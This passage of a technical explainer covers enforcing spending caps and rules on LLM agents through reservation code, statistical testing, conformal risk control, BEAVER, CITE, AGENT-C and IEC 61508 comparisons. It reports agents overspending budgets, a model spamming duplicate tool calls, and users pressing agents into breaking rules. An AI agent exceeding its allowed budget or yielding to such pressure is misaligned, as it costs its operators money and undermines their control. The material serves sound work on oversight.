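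Code can enforce a budget by reserving money before an action and settling the exact cost afterwards. Let S be the amount spent, R the total reserved for actions still in progress, and u the most that the next action could cost. The program allows the action only if

S + R + u ≤ B

When the action finishes, the program replaces the reserved amount with the amount actually used. As long as no action uses more than its reserved amount, total use can't exceed B.

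In the lamp example, the assistant could reserve $520 for the first order to allow for up to $40 in delivery charges. That leaves $280 of the $800, so the program blocks the second order even if the first invoice hasn't arrived. If the first order costs $490, the program releases the other $30.

Khan built a tool of this kind to limit what agents spend on model calls. In one test with a tight cap, agents overspent in all 30 runs without the tool and in none with it. Khan was testing his own tool, but he also reports that a four-line counter in ordinary code did just as well when only one agent was running. For a single agent, then, the protection comes from checking the estimated cost before each call.

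Coordination matters more when several agents share a budget. When agents spent from a shared counter without taking turns to update it, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A counter that allowed only one update at a time prevented every overrun, as did Khan's tool. The tool's advantage is that its programming language, Rust, rejects code that copies a budget or spends the same money twice, so a developer can't accidentally make either mistake.

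The reserved amount has to be high enough to cover the real cost, which makes the scheme conservative. Khan's default method reserves about four to six times a call's actual cost. A single agent gets the difference back after each call, so the excess affects it mainly when its budget is nearly gone. Many agents working in parallel could tie up much of the budget in reservations. A method that adjusts its estimates reserved a median of 2.1 times the actual cost. A third method, which obtains a more exact token count before each call, reserved close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds.

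Reasoning models are an important exception because their providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual limit on output length doesn't restrict. A call can then cost more than the program reserved, and the agent can go over budget even though the check worked as designed. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models. The program also relies on the provider to report usage accurately.

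A blocked action still leaves the task unfinished. When Khan set a cap too low for the agent to work, his tool avoided overspending by not starting. In the tool-calling tests by Ye and colleagues, where code discarded any call over the total limit, no model completed more than 34.5% of the tasks in either mode.

Blocking an action doesn't necessarily stop an agent from attempting it. In a version of the trading test with several cooperating agents, Grok 4.20 requested 1,363 calls to essentially the same function in one response. The surrounding code limited the number of calls and removed duplicates, but the model did this again at later stages, and the run never finished properly.

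Sampling is more useful once such code is in place. After the first lamp order, the assistant could draft five smaller orders for the second branch and let the program discard any that cost more than the remaining balance. If each draft independently has a 60% chance of being too expensive, all five will fail about 8% of the time, and the assistant will have to ask a person. Otherwise, the branch gets an order that fits the budget.

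## Can sampling-based prompting support a compliance guarantee?

Sampling-based prompting can support a guarantee that violations will stay below a stated rate, but only if that rate is fairly high and future requests resemble the tested ones. To guarantee that violations can't occur, a developer needs code outside the model that blocks them.

A claim of compliance can mean four different things. Here they are for the purchase-order assistant and its $500 cap:

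| Claim | Example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Measured violation rate | "None of the 300 test orders exceeded the cap." | The program that checked the orders works correctly. |
| Statistical bound for future requests | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of future orders will exceed the cap." | Future requests resemble the tested ones, and the model and prompt stay the same. |
| Bound for one prompt | "For this request, the chance of an order over the cap is between 9% and 10%." | The calculation uses the model's exact token probabilities and its actual decoding settings. |
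| Enforcement | "The system can't place an order over the cap." | The limit, the prices and the code are right, and every order passes through the code. |

Each claim is stronger than the one before, except that a bound for one prompt covers only a single request.

### What a clean test supports

A measured rate describes only the tested outputs. To draw a conclusion about future orders, a developer has to ask how likely the same result would be if the true violation rate were higher.

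Suppose each order exceeds the cap with an independent probability v. The chance that all n test orders comply is then (1 − v)^n. If this chance is below 5%, a clean test would be surprising, so the developer can rule out v at 95% confidence. The highest rate that the test fails to rule out is the solution of (1 − v)^n = 0.05, which is

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, v is 0.99%, so the developer can claim only that the violation rate is below 1%. Lower rates take many more tests:

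| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

At one test per second, three million tests would take about five weeks, and the developer would have to repeat them after any change to the model or prompt. A single violation in 300 tests would also raise the upper limit on the violation rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

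The tests have to be independent, which usually means using different requests. The clinical question-answering system with the 75-word limit met all its requirements in 470 test cases, but those cases covered only 47 questions. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.64% if all 470 tests were independent, but it is 6.2% if only the 47 questions are.

Testing many prompts and keeping the best one also weakens the claim. A prompt with a true violation rate of 1% passes 300 tests without a violation 4.9% of the time. If a developer tries ten such prompts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The developer should therefore test the chosen prompt again on new requests.

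### Conformal risk control

A system can lower its error rate by withholding answers that seem unreliable. Conformal risk control is a method for deciding which answers to withhold so that the rest meet a target error rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examined how well it works for language models. The version he tested has six steps:

1. Give each answer a reliability score, such as the share of ten samples that agree with it.
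2. Collect test requests, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is wrong.
3. Choose a target error rate α and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails.
4. Start with a strict score threshold. Take the test answers that reach it, calculate their error rate and add a safety margin for chance.
5. If the total is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and keep the last one that passed.
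6. In use, return an answer only if its score reaches that threshold. Otherwise, use the fallback.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate of the returned answers is then at most α. This holds only if the test requests and future requests are drawn independently from the same source.

The simplest safety margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of test answers that reach the threshold. If δ is 10% and 1,000 test orders reach the threshold, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If 1% of those orders exceed the cap, adding the margin gives 4.9%, which meets a target of 5%. With 500 orders, the margin alone is 5.5 points, so the threshold fails even if every order complies.

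Kotte also tested margins that shrink when the results vary little. One of them is about 7/n when there are no violations and δ is 10%, so a target of 0.1% requires about 7,000 test orders with no violations, compared with 1.5 million for the simple margin.

A better margin can't help much if the model is wrong too often. Let μ be the model's error rate and p the share of answers that the system returns. At most αp of all answers can be returned errors, and at most 1 − p can be withheld errors. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

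share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 10% of the assistant's orders exceed the cap and the target is 1%, the system must withhold at least 9.1% of orders. In one of Kotte's tasks, extracting names from text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%. To reach a target of 10%, any system using that model would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the minimum was 35.6%.

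A system can withhold this little only if its score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between samples was the best of Kotte's six scores on seven of eight datasets. On those seven, it ranked right answers above wrong ones only about 60% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Voting can therefore contribute to a statistical guarantee, but the system may have to withhold many right answers.

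Kotte tested six open models on extracting information, answering questions and classifying text, in tasks that set no numerical limits. He tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets of up to 20%. Depending on the margin, the method could certify only 51 to 80 of them, mainly because the models' error rates were well above the targets. With the margin that certified the most combinations, the method issued 409 certificates over five random splits of the data, and only one failed on the test data.

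The guarantee often failed when the requests changed. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better, because the system received correctness feedback only on the answers it returned. A monitor that also received this feedback on withheld answers met the target in all 16 cases, by withholding answers whenever it couldn't certify them.

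For a spending cap, a validator can provide both a perfect score and this full feedback. It withholds only the orders that exceed the cap, which the system can then redraw. Conformal risk control is more useful for requirements that code can't check, such as whether a summary is accurate.

A guarantee on the average violation rate can also hide high rates on particular requests, as in the earlier mix of easy and hard ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) addresses this by adjusting the threshold to features of the prompt. On simulated data, the adjusted threshold kept the error rate close to the target for both easy and hard prompts, whereas a single threshold let through too many errors on the hard ones.

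A developer who knows that one supplier's price list causes trouble could use the supplier as a feature, but this doesn't protect groups of requests that the features don't identify. Ye, Pan and Li note that an exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without further assumptions.

### Calculating the risk for one prompt

For a single prompt, a developer can calculate the risk from the model's token probabilities instead of estimating it from samples. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, developed a method that does this step by step:

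1. Run the model on the prompt to get the probability of every possible next token.
2. Take the most probable output that is still unresolved. If it is incomplete, run the model again to see how it could continue.
3. If it is complete, check it with a program and add its probability to either the compliant total or the violating total.
4. Repeat until every unresolved output is very unlikely or the budget runs out.

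The probability of a compliant output is at least the compliant total and at most 1 minus the violating total. These bounds hold no matter when the process stops, and the gap between them is the combined probability of the unresolved outputs.

Suppose a model is drafting a one-line order with a $500 cap and has only the number of $120 lamps left to write. It gives "4" a probability of 90% and "5" a probability of 9%, and divides the last 1% among other tokens. After checking "4" and "5", BEAVER can conclude that the chance of exceeding the cap is between 9% and 10%.

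Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models for leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to elicit violations. They classified a prompt as safe if the chance of a compliant output was at least 90% and as risky otherwise. They also tested a method that bounds the same probability by sampling, with the same maximum number of model runs per prompt.

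For Llama-3.3-70B on toxic text, BEAVER classified 280 prompts (279 risky and one safe), while sampling classified 34. For insecure code, BEAVER classified 180 and sampling classified 151. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on both tasks.

However, BEAVER's bounds were often too wide to show that the violation rate was low. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the lower and upper bounds on the chance of compliance averaged 68% and 91%. The outputs in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and the number of possible outputs grows rapidly with length. BEAVER can use any deterministic program as its checker, so computing useful bounds might be feasible for a short purchase order, but it would be much harder for a 200-word answer.

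BEAVER also needs the model's full token probabilities, which hosted model services usually don't provide. The published results cover only sampling at temperature 1. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and then bounded the risk of the final answer, so the bounds don't cover other reasoning the model might have written.

A bound on the risk for one sample can also give a bound for a majority vote. Suppose the assistant chooses between a $480 order and a $600 order, and only the $600 order exceeds the cap. If it picks the $600 order 9% to 10% of the time, a majority vote of five samples exceeds the cap in 0.63% to 0.86% of cases. The vote formula is more reliable here because repeated samples for one prompt all have the same risk.

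### Certifying the most common answer

Another kind of certificate applies to the vote. A developer may want to stop sampling as soon as one answer is clearly ahead, but checking after every sample makes it more likely that they will stop on a lead that arose by chance. A statistical test is anytime-valid if its stated error rate holds no matter when the developer stops.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, developed a test of this kind for majority voting. The developer names an answer r before sampling begins, and the test tries to show that r is the model's most common answer. To compare r with a rival answer a, it calculates

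E = (1 + λ)^N(r) · (1 − λ)^N(a)

where N(r) and N(a) are the numbers of votes for each answer and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The full method averages E over several values of λ. Each vote for r raises E, and each vote for a lowers it. If r is no more common than a, the chance that E ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With λ = 0.5, twelve votes against one give an E of about 65.

The test also has to allow for answers that haven't appeared yet. With an overall error rate of 5%, an answer missing from the first 13 samples could still have a probability of up to 33%. CITE therefore certifies r only if it can also show that r is more probable than any unseen answer could be.

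In one experiment on emergency-room decisions, CITE certified an answer from Qwen3-30B in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. But CITE certifies only that an answer is the most common one, which, as Ota and colleagues point out, doesn't mean it is right.

CITE's certification doesn't show that the answer complies with a limit. On a hard request, the assistant picks the $600 order in 82% of samples. CITE would probably soon certify, correctly, that this order is the most common answer, but the order would still exceed the cap.

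### Enforcement during generation

Enforcement means that code decides whether an action can go ahead. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called AGENT-C that does this for an agent's tool calls. A developer first writes the rules in a formal language. For example, the agent must confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. The system then works as follows:

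1. The model writes a tool call.
2. AGENT-C adds the proposed call to its record of earlier calls and looks up any facts that the rules require, such as who placed the order.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether the record can still satisfy every rule.
4. If it can, the call goes ahead. If not, AGENT-C discards the call and the model generates another.
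5. If the attempts run out, AGENT-C records an error and the agent continues without making the call.

With open models, AGENT-C uses constrained generation, which controls the format of the call token by token and can go back to an earlier point in the text without reprocessing the whole prompt. Commercial services don't provide the token probabilities this requires, so AGENT-C instead prompts the model again for a whole new call, which is essentially the validator loop. Sampling-based prompting can therefore be part of an enforced guarantee, as long as code decides which samples the system uses.

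Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows how often the agents followed all the rules and how often they also completed the task.

| Model | Tasks | Followed all rules: alone | Followed all rules: with AGENT-C | Completed task: alone | Completed task: with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
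| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Blocking calls increased the number of completed tasks, partly because a task counted as complete only if the agent had followed every rule.

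Enforcement made a larger difference when users tried to get the agent to break a rule. On 17 such tasks for the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules 23.5% of the time without AGENT-C and 100% with it.

The 100% figure is also expected from AGENT-C's design, because Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a tool call, it still satisfies them after any call that AGENT-C allows.

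### What enforcement leaves out

The proof covers only the rules the developer wrote and relies on the facts AGENT-C looks up. Like a validator, AGENT-C will enforce a wrong limit as reliably as a right one. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could translate a written policy into formal rules that gave the same test results as rules written by hand. This saves work, but a person still has to check that the rules match the policy.

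The rules in these tests mostly concerned the order of actions and facts about an account, not amounts. But the rule language includes addition and comparison, so a developer could write a rule that caps each order at $500. A rule for the $5,000 monthly budget would need other code to supply the amount already spent. AGENT-C also assumes that no other process changes this information during a check, an assumption that would fail if two assistants shared a budget.

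Blocking an agent's actions can't make it take an action that a rule requires. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close a file after opening it, the agent might try to finish with the file still open. AGENT-C then ends the run with an error, but the file stays open. The results above also show that agents often fail to complete the task even when they follow every rule.

### Is a low failure rate enough?

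There is a good case for enforcing every hard limit outside the model. Checking a spending cap takes little code, so developers have no strong reason to accept violations that the code could prevent. Establishing a very low violation rate would take an unreasonable amount of testing. Tests on ordinary requests can also miss what happens when users push against the rules, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show.

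The opposing view is that no system is perfectly reliable, not even ordinary code. Engineers accept this and ask whether failures are rare enough given the harm they could cause. The best-known example of this approach is IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of acceptable failure rates. Part 5, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives example methods for working out which level a risk requires.

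itemis, a software company, lists the ranges:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 1 is harder to meet than it may look. According to a guide by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, it allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. This limit applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, so it means at most about one dangerous failure per decade.

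The purchase-order cap applies to every order, so the hourly rates are the relevant comparison. If the assistant places ten orders an hour, SIL 1 allows fewer than one violation per 100,000 hours, or one per million orders. The standard is a useful benchmark, though it wouldn't apply here because an order over the cap is not normally a safety hazard.

### Can voting or self-critique meet the standard?

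The table compares the earlier examples with the SIL 1 limit. "Equal risk" means every request has a 10% chance of an order over the cap, and "mix" means the mix of easy and hard requests whose average chance is also 10%.

| Method | Violation rate per order | Compared with the SIL 1 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 10% | 100,000 times too high |
| Self-check with redrawing, equal risk | 4.5% | 45,000 times too high |
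| Vote of 5, equal risk | 0.86% | 8,600 times too high |
| Vote of 15, equal risk | 0.003% | About 34 times too high |
| Vote of 23, equal risk | 0.00005% | Within the limit |
| Vote of 5, mix | 9.6% | 96,000 times too high |

In theory, a vote of 23 samples would meet the SIL 1 rate, but only if the model chooses the compliant order more often than not on practically every request. If the $600 order is the more likely choice on even one request in 100,000, a large vote will break the limit. To rule this out by testing alone, a developer would need about three million tests on independent requests without a violation.

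Engineers can sometimes avoid that much testing by calculating the failure rate of a system from those of its parts. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes such calculations, including one for an airbag system. Watts and Sokol calculated their estimate of one failure in a trillion for a panel of checkers in a similar way, but they assumed that the checkers make independent errors.

Safety engineers account for the chance that a component and its backup will fail together. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) checks how well duplicate parts resist failures with a common cause, then assumes in one calculation that 10% of failures affect both parts. If 10% of the assistant's violations had a common cause that affected every sample, about 1% of orders would exceed the cap no matter how many samples voted. In the mix, 82% of violations come from the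 hard requests, and voting makes violations on those requests more frequent.

Even meeting the failure rate wouldn't be enough. According to itemis, the figures apply to random hardware failures, and probabilities are not a meaningful way to assess systematic faults, such as software errors. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system. ABB, an engineering company, lists three conditions for reaching a level: a suitable architecture, a low enough failure rate, and protection against systematic faults.

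Some of a language model's violations vary between samples. These are random, so a developer can measure them. Others recur in most samples and behave more like software faults.

A careful development process may not solve this either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that following the recommended techniques is not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

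Voting and self-critique therefore can't meet IEC 61508 on current evidence. They could still meet a looser standard for limits where a violation does little harm. For example, an office might accept that up to 1% of its summaries run over 200 words. Finding no violations on 300 varied requests would be reasonable evidence that a method meets this target, provided the office repeats the test whenever the model, the prompt or the requests change.

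For stricter limits, a developer can accept a stated failure rate and still enforce the limit outside the model. The code that compares an order with the $500 cap is ordinary software, so the developer can build and test it with established methods. The model can then be much less reliable than the system as a whole.
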